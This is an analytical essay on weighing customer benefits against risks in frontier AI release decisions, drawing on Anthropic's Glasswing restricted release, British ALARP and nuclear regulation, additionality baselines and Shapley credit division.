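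A biased judge can still reach the right verdict, but the objection is a reason to give more credit to claims that outsiders can check. Anthropic's support for a bill is on the public record. Its customers' gains are harder to check, and its future conduct can't be checked yet. If most of the strategic benefit depends on that future conduct, Anthropic is asking for credit for things it hasn't yet done.

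### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing offers better evidence, because it produced results that people outside Anthropic could partly check. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Because that ability could help attackers break into software as well as help defenders repair it, Anthropic limited access to organisations that maintain important software, and its terms allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic told Platformer, for *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, that it had briefed senior US officials on the model's offensive and defensive abilities before the launch.

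Anthropic states in a footnote that its decision not to make the model generally available did not stem from its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It had concluded that catastrophic risks in the categories it rated remained low, so a general release might well have passed the policy's formal test. The clearest example of Anthropic adjusting a release to its benefits and risks was therefore a decision made outside the policy.

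Anthropic claimed that defenders would get a head start. Most of the evidence since then is counts of flaws. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, and The Next Web puts Glasswing's total at 10,000 critical flaws in a month. The *Public Benefit Report* gives a figure of more than 33,000, but that covers Claude in general and includes flaws one step below critical. Demand was evidently strong, since Anthropic (2026) announced on 2 June that it was extending Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

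Finding a flaw protects users only after someone repairs it and they install the repair. These totals do not show how often that happened, or how many of the flaws an older model or ordinary security software would have found. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

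This weakens the claim of benefit, because defenders mainly need to find flaws, not exploit them as attackers must. Exploiting flaws can also help defenders by showing which are dangerous enough to repair first. Still, as of June there was stronger evidence for the danger that led Anthropic to restrict the model than for the benefit it hoped to provide.

How much the head start was worth also depends on when rivals would have caught up. By August, four months after the launch, OpenAI could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra. If OpenAI would have reached that point by then anyway, Anthropic's partners benefited from a few extra months to prepare for the danger. But Mowshowitz believes that falling behind Anthropic has made OpenAI push harder. To the extent that he is right, Anthropic brought forward part of the danger its partners were preparing for.

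The restriction did not hold completely. In April, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get unauthorised access to its models. According to The Next Web, they could access Mythos Preview, among other models, for about two weeks without its blocking filters for biology. Anthropic cut off the access the day it learned of it, and the contractors did not take the model itself. A limited release reduces how many people could misuse a model, but the developer should not assume that only approved partners can reach it.

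### What a restricted release does to the claim

Once a developer can choose a restricted release, it can no longer justify a general one by comparing it with no release at all. Suppose a model that is good at finding flaws would have these effects in a year (the figures are invented):

| | Gains | Expected harm | Gains minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Restricted release to defenders | $8 billion | $1 billion | $7 billion |
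| General release | $10 billion | $4 billion | $6 billion |

General release looks good next to no release, with $6 billion more in gains than in harm. But moving from restricted to general release adds only $2 billion in gains and $3 billion in harm, so the public would be better off if the developer stopped at the restricted release. Under a balancing rule, wider access is worthwhile only if

*gains from general release − gains from restricted release > harm from general release − harm from restricted release.*

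The developer can count the first $8 billion as a benefit of the restricted release, but it cannot count it again to justify opening access to everyone.

The flaws that Glasswing partners found are therefore a weak argument for a general release of Mythos Preview. Wider access would have helped defenders outside the programme, such as small firms, and allowed all the uses that the partners' terms ruled out, including ordinary programming and scientific research. Those gains could have been very large, though only the improvement over Claude Opus 4.6, which customers already had, would count. The harm from wider access should fall as partners repair the flaws they find, so a general release that fails the comparison of benefits and harms in April could pass it by the autumn.

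Anthropic has since built this distinction into its products. In June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, June 2026). *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) announced two versions of a single underlying model. Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2.

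Anthropic offers two versions, so it can judge the benefits of each separately. A hospital that uses Fable for its paperwork already gets its savings with the filters on, so those savings are not a reason to loosen them. If the filters stop a vaccine laboratory from doing useful work, the work it could do with Mythos is a reason to give that laboratory access. It would be a reason to remove the filters for everyone only if most of the laboratories that need access could not be vetted.

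## Does an argument from benefits belong in a safety case?

Anthropic assesses risks and benefits together in its risk reports and reaches a single verdict. British nuclear regulation separates them. A minister weighs the benefits of a type of reactor before anyone builds it, and the operator then has to show that its plant is safe without appealing to the value of the electricity. Benefits still influence how safe the plant has to be, but mostly through limits that the operator doesn't set.

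### Two views of "safe enough"

A safety case has to show that a system is safe enough. If "safe enough" means only that the risk is low, benefits have no place in the safety case. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) take roughly this view in *Safety cases for frontier AI*. They count a system as safe enough if it does not pose unacceptable risk, and they assume it is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. In their illustration, the risk is unacceptable if a model has at least a 1 in 10 million chance each year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. A hospital's savings from using the model are not evidence about that chance. A board or regulator can consider the savings later, when it uses the reviewed safety case to decide about the release.

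If the argument about risk is kept separate from the argument about benefits, an expert on pathogens can check it without having an opinion on the value of quicker paperwork. Reviewers can also more easily notice that the argument about risk has failed when it isn't presented alongside large benefits that seem to make up for the failure.

The opposing view is that nobody can call a risk acceptable without knowing what benefit it brings. Many people would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of death from a treatment for a serious illness, but few would accept it for a better spelling checker. Britain's nuclear safety regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), defines tolerating a risk in *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) as being willing to live with it "in order to secure certain benefits", confident that someone is controlling it properly.

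A footnote in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) largely reconciles the two views. Regulators often advise ignoring benefits once a risk is above the acceptable limit. Koessler and her co-authors take this as advice for people applying a limit, and argue that people setting one should always take benefits into account. Similarly, a government considers how much people gain from fast travel when it sets a speed limit, but a driver may not exceed it to get to an important meeting.

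### Gross disproportion

A limit leaves open how much effort to spend on risks below it. In Britain, the main rule for that comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case about a miner killed when part of an underground roadway collapsed. The rule requires a mine owner to compare the risk with the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner may leave out a safeguard only by showing that the two are grossly disproportionate and that the risk is insignificant compared with the sacrifice. Engineers call a risk that meets this test "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

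The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, says an employer has to adopt a safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. A safeguard can therefore be compulsory even if it costs more than it is worth in money. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five staff bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

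The courts have not specified how large the disproportion must be. For high risks, ONR starts from a factor of 10, a figure from the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. In 2001 HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million. At that value, an operator facing a high risk might have to spend up to £10 million on a measure that would prevent one death, whereas an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify spending only £1 million.

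The "benefits" in this test are those of the safeguard. The electricity a plant generates doesn't count on either side, because the plant would usually generate just as much with the safeguard. The value of the activity matters only when a safeguard would reduce it. The Ministry of Defence (2019) explicitly counts "loss of defence capability" among the costs of reducing a risk. For example, if extra armour made a vehicle too slow to be useful, the lost speed would be a reason not to add the armour.

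ONR is stricter about arguments from the public good. Operators sometimes cite national security or "keeping the lights on" in their safety cases, and ONR tells them that such claims should not be part of an argument that risk is ALARP. ONR first judges whether the operator has done enough. If it has not, ONR may consider some wider factors when deciding what action to take, such as whether stopping work at one site would raise the risk at another. It leaves questions of national interest to others because it lacks the legal authority and knowledge to judge them.

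### The upper limit

The gross disproportion test could permit an enormous risk if every way of reducing it were extremely expensive. HSE therefore adds an upper limit. In HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the regulator divides risks into three regions:

| Region | Yearly risk of death to one person | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public | Ruled out "whatever the level of benefits", unless there are exceptional reasons |
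| Tolerable | Between the limits | People accept the risk for the sake of the benefits, provided it is ALARP |
| Broadly acceptable | Below about 1 in a million | HSE usually asks for nothing more unless a further measure is reasonably practicable |

HSE has a separate limit for large accidents. It regards the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year. That figure comes from the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger there, and ministers decided that the danger remaining after improvements was just tolerable. The limit therefore rests on a political judgement, and the ministers who made it presumably knew what would be lost if the plants closed.

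Even the upper limit has exceptions. HSE accepts that emergency crews may briefly face intolerable risks to save lives. ONR may let a nuclear site operate above its policy limits if no reasonably practicable measure would reduce the risk in the short term and the operator has a plan to reduce it later. ONR needs this exception because nobody can switch off a store of radioactive waste. The operator must show that it has no safer option, and it cannot rely on the site's profitability instead.

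Most industries are well below the upper limit. In 1999/2000 about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died in accidents at work, a rate roughly a twentieth of the limit for workers. The ALARP duty therefore has more effect on how safe a workplace is than the limit does.

### Justification in radiation protection

Radiation protection has a similar structure, but it starts with a formal decision about benefits. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent body of experts, recommends three principles. A practice that exposes people to radiation must do more good than harm (justification). Those in charge must keep exposure as low as reasonably achievable (optimisation). No individual's dose may exceed a fixed limit, except for patients, who benefit from their own exposure. In Britain the usual yearly limits are 20 millisieverts for workers and 1 millisievert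 for members of the public.

In Britain, the energy secretary made the first judgement on a new reactor, the French-designed EPR, and approved it in October 2010. The UK government's *The reasons for the Secretary of State's Decision as Justifying Authority* (2010) has a whole part on benefits. The minister judged a class of practice, generating electricity with reactors of this design, rather than a particular power station. Approval did not entitle any operator to expose people to more radiation. Each operator still needed a site licence, had to obey the dose limits and had to reduce risk until it was as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

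Both systems thus use benefits to decide whether an activity is worth considering, and both consider the value of what a safeguard would sacrifice when deciding how much precaution is reasonable. Neither lets an operator exceed the cap by estimating larger gains for its customers.

### A release with a cheap safeguard missing

Suppose a model would benefit customers by $10 billion a year and cause $1 billion a year in expected harm. A rule that only weighs benefits against harms would permit the release, even though the developer has not added an available filter that would cost $20 million a year and prevent $300 million of the harm.

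Under the gross disproportion test, the developer has to add the filter. The $10 billion in customers' gains doesn't justify leaving it out, because customers would get those gains with the filter too. Their gains matter only if the filter also blocks legitimate work. The table adds the value of that lost work to the filter's cost, as the Ministry of Defence does with lost capability, and uses a disproportion factor of 10. All the figures are invented.

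| Safeguard | Yearly cost, including lost work | Harm prevented | Required by ordinary cost-benefit analysis? | Required under gross disproportion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter that blocks only misuse | $20 million | $300 million | Yes | Yes |
| Filter that also blocks some research | $500 million | $300 million | No | Yes |
| Filter that blocks a lot of research | $5 billion | $300 million | No | No |
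| The same filter, with exemptions for vetted laboratories | $500 million | $250 million | No | Yes |

In the third row, customers' gains are a good reason to leave the filter out if the remaining risk is below the cap. But the developer then has to look for a way to get most of the protection while giving up fewer of those gains. Exempting vetted laboratories from the filter, much as Anthropic does by offering Mythos 5.2 separately, recovers most of the research the filter would block, so the developer has to do that instead of leaving the filter out.

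This is stricter than Anthropic's risk-benefit determination, which a release could pass without a cheap safeguard unless another part of the policy required it. For example, when Anthropic's biology filters were not running on its human feedback platforms, a British safety inspector would have compared the cost of extending the filters with the danger of giving those platforms' users unfiltered access, without counting the good that Claude did for everyone else.

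One weakness of applying the test to AI is that the developer would usually estimate the value of the lost work, and a high estimate would let it omit the safeguard. HSE normally avoids such calculations by relying on established good practice, but little exists for frontier models. For new technologies with potentially serious consequences, HSE expects a more detailed comparison of risk and sacrifice.

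A benefit belongs in a safety case if it reduces risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes an established principle called "globally at least equivalent", under which an organisation may accept one risk if it has reduced risk elsewhere by at least as much. For example, if a model helps attackers break into hospitals' computers but helps defenders even more, an estimate of the risk the model adds should include the defenders' gains. The developer would need to show that attacks became less common or less damaging, and other benefits to the hospitals, such as quicker paperwork, would not count.

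### Proposals for AI limits

Koessler and colleagues argue that developers should define limits on risk directly, as the maximum chance of a given amount of harm. Developers should use these limits to help set capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Larger benefits would justify a higher limit on risk. Ideally, regulators would set the limit, because they have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies.

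Maritime regulators have calculated such a limit from benefits. They worked out how much benefit to society should accompany each expected death, using aviation as their model because it had good data and an excellent safety record. They estimated the benefits from company revenues. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, since revenue may not reflect gains such as fundamental scientific advances. A limit based on revenue would also allow a developer with high prices to take more risk than one that gave the same service away.

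They think risk limits should inform a company's decision but not determine it, because estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable. They even allow that a company might keep a capability threshold after learning that it permits too much risk, because the capabilities are so beneficial. Benefits then count again when the company applies the limit, which is when it has the most to gain from overstating them.

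Practice has changed since 2024, but not in the way these proposals recommended. Ziosi and colleagues found in April 2026 that companies still mostly relied on capability thresholds, applied them inconsistently and often left out the safety margin that the European Code of Practice now requires. They also found little guidance on combining separate risks, so it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should block a model that is otherwise safe. Some developers, including Google DeepMind, have adopted safety cases for particular risks. But Ziosi and colleagues say it is an open question whether a method designed for mature technologies suits AI, because a safety case cannot rule out dangers that nobody has thought of.

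They are also sceptical of combining risks and benefits in a single sum. Cost-benefit analysis works badly when uncertainty is high and harms are difficult to quantify, and both are true of decisions about frontier AI. This is a reason to doubt a balancing rule, but a numerical cap on risk also needs reliable estimates, and no test of a model could directly confirm that its chance of causing a disaster is below 1 in 10 million a year.

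The risk of deliberate misuse is especially hard to quantify. ONR does not apply its risk framework to nuclear security, because attacks planned by an intelligent adversary can't be estimated numerically. It relies instead on the government's assessment of the threat, the attractiveness and vulnerability of each target, and the possible consequences. A cap on AI misuse might also have to be non-numerical, such as a rule against releasing a model that gives specified help with a biological weapon.

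### Are caps arbitrary?

Regulators set widely different limits on risk. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. British authorities treated a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable for the transport of dangerous substances. Swiss authorities set the equivalent limit for tunnels and fixed installations at 1 in a billion. The British limit is 100,000 times higher, a gap that the differences between the activities can hardly explain.

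A cap can also lead to more deaths. Suppose a medical model would save 1,000 people a year but carried a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 10,000. Such accidents would kill an average of 10 people a year. If HSE's limit for large accidents at industrial sites applied to this model, it would forbid the release, and on average 990 more people would die each year.

Defenders of caps reply that these estimates come from a developer that wants to release the model. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies have a strong incentive to find a risk acceptable after they have measured it, and that setting a limit in advance makes this harder. In the example, the developer would have to be wrong by a factor of 100 before the release did more harm than good, but an error that large is possible. If rival models would have saved 950 of the 1,000 people anyway, and the true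 chance of the accident was 1 in 100, the release would save 50 people a year and kill 100 on average.

The reply only partly succeeds, because the developer can also understate the risk, and a cap gives it more reason to do so. But a cap leaves outsiders with one self-interested estimate to check instead of two. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about each stage of a biological attack, from the first idea to the release of the pathogen, so that no assessor can easily steer the final figure. HSE also has a reason for caps that does not depend on bias. It believes society regards some consequences as too extreme to risk, however unlikely they are.

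If the medical model's benefits really were that large and certain, it would be a good candidate for the "exceptional reasons" that HSE allows. But the developer should not grant the exception itself, because it could rely on the same inflated estimate that the cap was meant to guard against.

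## How much of a customer's gain does the release cause?

Where several developers compete, a release may cause only a small part of its customers' gains. If a hospital saves $5 million a year with a new model but would have saved $4 million with a rival's, the release accounts for $1 million a year. Governments have made this calculation for decades when assessing regulations, roads and housing schemes, and their methods suit AI reasonably well. These methods also guard against an error that favours the developer, which is to subtract the risks rivals would have created anyway but not the benefits they would have provided.

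### Value, resources and fees

Economists value a product at the most its users would pay for it, then subtract the resources that people use up in providing and adopting it:

*total gain = value to users − resources used*

The fee isn't in this formula because it only affects how the two sides share the gain. The hospital in the first section pays $2 million a year and saves staff time worth $5 million. Suppose serving it takes $500,000 of computing and support. The total gain is $4.5 million, of which the hospital gets $3 million and the developer $1.5 million. If the developer raised its fee by $1 million, it would get $2.5 million and the hospital $2 million, but the total would stay the same. The hospital's effort counts as a cost too. If its staff spent time worth $1 million checking the model's work, the total would fall to $3.5 million.

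Revenue is therefore largely a transfer from one party to another. In the United States, the main rules for handling transfers are in Circular A-4, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) wrote for agencies that assess regulations. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* recounts that OMB issued a revision in November 2023 and rescinded it in early 2025, so the 2003 version is in force. Under that version, agencies leave transfers, including monopoly profits, out of their totals of benefits and costs and discuss separately who gains and who loses.

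*The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guide to appraising public spending and regulation, defines a transfer more narrowly, as money that changes hands without a good or service in return, such as a tax or a grant. A fee for using a model is therefore not a transfer. But British appraisers start from market prices as an estimate of what a product is worth, and look for a better estimate where, for example, the seller has market power. The fee can therefore be used to estimate the value of the service when there is no better evidence, but it isn't a benefit on top of that value.

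Both governments count mainly the effects on their own residents. A developer that sells worldwide, and whose model could cause harm worldwide, should count effects worldwide. It should also use the same scope for gains and harms, since counting customers in fifty countries but victims in only one would make a release look better than it is.

### Deadweight, displacement and substitution

British appraisers start with the gross gain and deduct whatever the project did not really add.

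| Deduction | Meaning | Example with an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Deadweight | Gains that would have occurred anyway | A hospital would have made most of its savings with last year's model |
| Displacement | Gains that others lose | An advertising agency uses the model to win a client from another agency |
| Substitution | A firm swaps one activity for a similar one to take advantage of an offer | A laboratory with free credits runs an analysis on the model instead of on its own software |

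These categories can overlap, and an appraiser should deduct each loss only once. The laboratory's analysis, for instance, could also count as deadweight. MHCLG, Britain's housing ministry, uses only two of the three deductions in its current guidance on housing schemes:

*additional share = (1 − deadweight) × (1 − displacement)*

In its example, a local authority wants £1 million to clear a contaminated site for 60 homes. Developers would probably have built on part of the site anyway, so deadweight is 20%. Displacement, meaning homes that others now won't build nearby, is 11%. The additional share is 0.8 × 0.89, or 71%, which is about 43 homes.

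The Homes and Communities Agency's *Additionality Guide* (2014), which the government has since withdrawn as out of date, has a fuller formula. The appraiser estimates what would happen with the project (subscript 1) and without it (subscript 0), and makes the same kinds of adjustment to both:

*net additional impact = G₁(1 − L₁)(1 − D₁)(1 − S₁)M₁ − G₀(1 − L₀)(1 − D₀)(1 − S₀)M₀*

G is the gross impact, L is leakage to people outside the target group, D is displacement, S is substitution and M is a multiplier for knock-on spending. In one of the agency's examples, a business support scheme has a gross impact of 500 jobs, 80 of which would have existed without it. With leakage of 10%, displacement of 50% and a multiplier of 1.15, the net impact is 218 jobs, less than half the gross figure.

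Knock-on spending (the multiplier) would not belong in a case for releasing a model. The UK government now tells appraisers to ignore it when they compare options, because almost any public spending produces it. The same reasoning applies to the jobs a developer supports by building data centres.

Displacement is easy to miss because studies usually leave out the losers. The agency cites an evaluation of City Challenge, a British programme for run-down urban areas, which found that displacement from business support was 8% within the target area but 75% across the country. A developer that surveys only its customers gets the equivalent of the 8% figure, because it learns that the advertising agency won a client but not that a competitor lost one.

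A release may also bring customers a gain sooner than they would otherwise get it. The Homes and Communities Agency counts the earlier arrival as additional, but it can be a small part of the total benefit. Where a site mostly has planning permission and public money would only speed up the building, MHCLG assumes that 80 to 100% of the benefit would have occurred anyway. Many AI releases are similar, because other developers are usually working on something comparable.

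MHCLG also considers it reasonable to assume that private benefits would arise without public money unless a market failure prevents them. Anthropic is claiming that such a failure exists when it argues that the market alone will not deliver the full benefits of AI in global health.

### Three baselines

Under Circular A-4, the baseline is an agency's best assessment of how the world would look without the proposed action. If several baselines are reasonable and the choice between them would significantly change the result, agencies consider measuring against each. The UK government calls its baseline "business as usual" and stresses that this doesn't mean doing nothing, because people will look for other ways to reach their goals. A hospital without the new model, for example, would probably look for another tool. The UK government also warns that overestimating the costs of business as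 usual makes a proposal look better than it is.

Suppose a developer's customers claim to gain $40 billion a year from its new model, and measurements support half of that. (The next section covers how well anyone can measure such gains.) The supported $20 billion shrinks further as the baseline changes.

| Baseline | Decision it suits | What the release adds |
|---|---|---|
| No model at all | Whether anyone should offer such models | $20 billion a year |
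| The next-best available model, which would provide four-fifths of the gain | Whether this developer should ever release its model | $4 billion a year |
| The same model three months later, with better safeguards | Whether to release now or wait | $1 billion in total |

Comparing a release with having no model at all would suit a government considering a ban on all models with a certain ability, or a developer so far ahead that its customers had no alternative. For most releases, this comparison gives one company credit for progress that the whole industry has made.

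The next-best model is the one customers would actually have used. If no rival has anything comparable, it may be the developer's own older model.

A developer that is still working on a safeguard can usually delay a model's release rather than cancel it. In the example, if the developer waits three months, customers use a rival's model in the meantime and lose a fifth of their gain for those months, which is $4 billion × 3/12, or $1 billion. After that, they have the new model whether or not the developer waited.

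### How quickly rivals catch up

The extra gain from a release lasts only until someone else offers an equally good model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) estimated how long open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, take to match closed ones. For each open-weight model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high on an index of benchmarks.

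On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days before that date. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

Other estimates of the lag are longer. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of roughly four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. If the private tests better reflect ordinary work, the public ones understate the lag.

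But many customers would switch to another closed model, and for them the lag can be zero. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists the scores that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had given the leading models by late October. Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53, while Kimi scored 55 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. A customer who lost access to any of the three models that scored 53 could have switched to another with the same score on the same day.

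Two models with the same benchmark score are not necessarily equally useful to a particular customer, though. To switch models, a hospital has to sign a new contract, check how the supplier handles patients' data and retrain its staff. This helps the developer's case, because rivals replace customers' gains more slowly than the benchmarks suggest. Attackers face fewer of these obstacles to switching.

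With a constant extra gain, and rivals who progress at their own pace, the cost of a delay to customers is

*extra gain per year × the delay or the rivals' catch-up time, whichever is shorter.*

In the example, a three-month delay costs customers $1 billion. If rivals caught up in three months, a six-month delay would also cost $1 billion, because customers could get the same gain elsewhere after the first three months. The formula understates the cost if rivals catch up partly by copying the new model or training on its outputs. A delay would then slow rivals too, so their customers would also lose something, but it would also postpone the risks from rivals' models.

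### The example with the risk included

Suppose that releasing the model without the safeguard adds a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a disaster that costs $10 trillion. That is $10 billion a year in expected harm, or $2.5 billion over the three months. Once the safeguard is ready, the developer will install it either way, and the extra risk will disappear. Suppose also that rivals' models already have such a safeguard, so none of this risk would exist without the release.

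| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' claims | | $40 billion a year |
| Part that measurement supports | $40 billion × 1/2 | $20 billion a year |
| Part that rivals would not have provided | $20 billion × 1/5 | $4 billion a year |
| Part that customers would lose in a three-month delay | $4 billion × 3/12 | $1 billion |
| Expected harm from not waiting | $10 trillion × 1/1,000 × 3/12 | $2.5 billion |

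Subtracting what rivals would have provided leaves $1 billion of customer gains for the three months, against $2.5 billion of expected harm, so the public would be $1.5 billion better off if the developer waited. The release would pass easily if the developer instead counted the full $10 billion that customers claim. Even after subtracting what rivals would have provided, the developer could still get the wrong answer by comparing a full year's gain of $4 billion with three months' risk.

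Suppose instead that rivals' models lack the safeguard, and that attackers would have used them to cause four-fifths of the expected harm anyway. The release then adds only $0.5 billion of expected harm, which is less than its $1 billion of benefits, so it passes again.

This verdict holds only if the decision depends entirely on weighing benefits against harms. A cap like HSE's limit for large industrial accidents could forbid the release regardless of how they compare.

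The result also depends on the developer being able to add the safeguard later. A company that publishes a model's weights can't take them back. Releasing the weights early would still give customers only $1 billion more than waiting, but the extra risk would continue after the three months. If rivals' models had the safeguard, that risk would amount to $10 billion in expected harm to the public every year.

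### Using the same baseline for benefits and risks

The two net comparisons in the example measure benefits and risks against the same baseline, a world in which rivals' models exist. A developer can make its case look much stronger by measuring only the risks against that baseline.

| Comparison over three months | Gain | Expected harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net gain against marginal risk, if rivals have the safeguard | $1 billion | $2.5 billion | Wait |
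| Net gain against marginal risk, if rivals lack it | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | Release, by 2 to 1 |
| Claimed gain against marginal risk, if rivals lack it | $10 billion | $0.5 billion | Release, by 20 to 1 |

The mixed comparison in the bottom row happens to give the right answer, but it makes a fairly close decision look overwhelming. In other cases it would give the wrong answer. If half of the risk would have arisen anyway, the release would add $1.25 billion of expected harm and only $1 billion of benefits, so the developer should wait. The mixed comparison would still favour release, by 8 to 1.

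In general, let B be the customers' measured gain and R the expected harm, both compared with a world without such models. Let b and r be the shares of each that would not have occurred without this release. The release is worthwhile if

*b × B > r × R.*

A developer that compares B with r × R exaggerates the release's benefits by a factor of 1/b. In the example, b is one-fifth, so the factor is five, and the customers' inflated claims double it to ten. A critic can make the opposite mistake by comparing b × B with R, which would block some releases that do more good than harm.

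Developers need to estimate what rivals would do because b and r can differ a lot. If the two were always equal, they would cancel out. Leaving out a safeguard is hardest to defend when rivals have good filters, because their models can then give a hospital most of the same savings but give an attacker little of the help that an unfiltered model would. When people can already download an equally capable model without effective filters, most of the risk exists with or without the release.

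Evidence about rivals therefore has to concern the specific danger being assessed. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. A developer could fairly cite this when estimating how much its own model adds to that kind of hacking, but it would be no reason to assume that attackers can already get help with a pathogen.

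Since b and r are hard to estimate, a developer could also publish what the UK government calls switching values, the values of an assumption at which the decision would reverse. A reader who doubts the developer's estimates could then see how wrong they would have to be to change the decision. In the example, the release is worthwhile only if less than 40% of the risk is additional. If all of it is additional, the release is worthwhile only if rivals would have provided less than half of the measured gain.

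### Dividing the credit

Most gains depend on more than one party. Suppose a hospital saves $6 million a year with a diagnostic tool that a software firm built on a developer's model. There would be no saving if any of the three dropped out, so each can truthfully claim that the full $6 million depends on its contribution. Adding the three claims gives $18 million, three times the real gain.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide such a total in 1953. Imagine that the parties join one at a time, and credit each with whatever its arrival adds. Then take the average over every possible order. Three parties can join in six orders. Here the gain appears only when the last one arrives, and each party is last in two of the six orders, so each gets a third, or $2 million. In general, party *i* gets

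*φᵢ = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]*

where *n* is the number of parties, *v(S)* is the gain that a group *S* can produce without the others, and *s* is the size of that group. The sum covers every group that leaves out party *i*. The shares always add up to the total gain, so the Shapley value avoids the triple counting.

Suppose the software firm and the hospital could have saved $4.8 million with a rival's model, so the developer's model adds $1.2 million. The firm and the hospital share the $4.8 million equally, and all three share the $1.2 million equally. The developer therefore gets $0.4 million, and the firm and the hospital get $2.8 million each.

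These shares depend on who counts as a party. If the rival developer also counts, the original developer's share rises to $0.8 million, and the rival gets $0.4 million for a model that the hospital never used. British appraisers sometimes avoid dividing a gain. MHCLG treats the benefits of new housing as a joint result of the homes and the roads, pipes and power lines they need. The UK government considers it "not meaningful" to divide the value of a group of projects that together cause a radical change.

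To decide whether to release a model, a developer needs to know the total difference the release makes, which at this hospital is $1.2 million a year, but it doesn't need to divide the credit. Suppose the release also causes $0.8 million of expected harm. The public would be $0.4 million better off with the release, but a developer that counted only its Shapley share of $0.4 million would not release the model. If the expected harm were $3 million, a developer that counted the full $6 million would release the model and leave the public $1.8 million worse off.

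Harm should be counted the same way. An attacker bears most of the blame for an attack, but the release decision depends on how much more likely the release makes the attack. A developer that counts everything its customers gain because of the release must also count the full increase in expected harm, not only its share of the blame.

The total difference the release makes also includes what other parties spend. Suppose no rival model exists, and the developer, the software firm and the hospital would each have to spend $2.5 million a year on the tool. Each might compare its own $2.5 million with the $6 million gain and go ahead, although together they would spend $7.5 million, which is more than the gain.

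Dividing the credit is more useful for rewarding contributors, or for adding up claims from a whole industry. "But for" claims count a gain several times when every party is necessary, and can miss it altogether when parties can replace each other. If two developers offer equally good models, neither adds anything to the hospital's savings, because the other would have provided them. Each developer can also claim that it added nothing to the harm from an attack, because the attacker could have used the other's model.

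Zero is the right figure for a developer that decides alone, since holding back its model would change nothing. A regulator that can require the same safeguard of every developer should not subtract what rivals would do, because its rule would apply to them too. It would have to compare everything customers would lose while waiting with all the risk the safeguard would remove.

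## How well are customers' gains measured?

Researchers know roughly how much time AI saves on some narrow tasks. They know much less about how much extra output results, and very little about how much of that output depends on one particular release rather than on AI in general. This last quantity matters most in a release decision, but developers tend to have the weakest evidence for it.

People's own impressions are a poor substitute for measurement. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a trial for METR with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they had known for five years on average, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. They expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they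 took 19% longer with AI.

The programmers mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown is out of date. But they misjudged the effect of using AI by almost 40 percentage points, which is still a reason for caution because so many claims of benefit rely on users' own reports.

Each kind of evidence supports a different claim:

| Evidence | What a developer could fairly claim from it |
|---|---|
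| Usage counts | Many hospitals use the model and keep using it |
| Testimonials and surveys | Some customers believe they gain, and can explain how |
| Estimates from conversation logs | People bring the model tasks that would probably take them about this long alone |
| Surveys of what users would accept to give AI up | Users value having AI tools, of any make, at about this much |
| Randomised trials | People like these finished tasks like these this much sooner |
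| Data on earnings and output | Workers or firms that adopted AI did better than similar ones that did not (if they did) |

### Usage counts, testimonials and surveys

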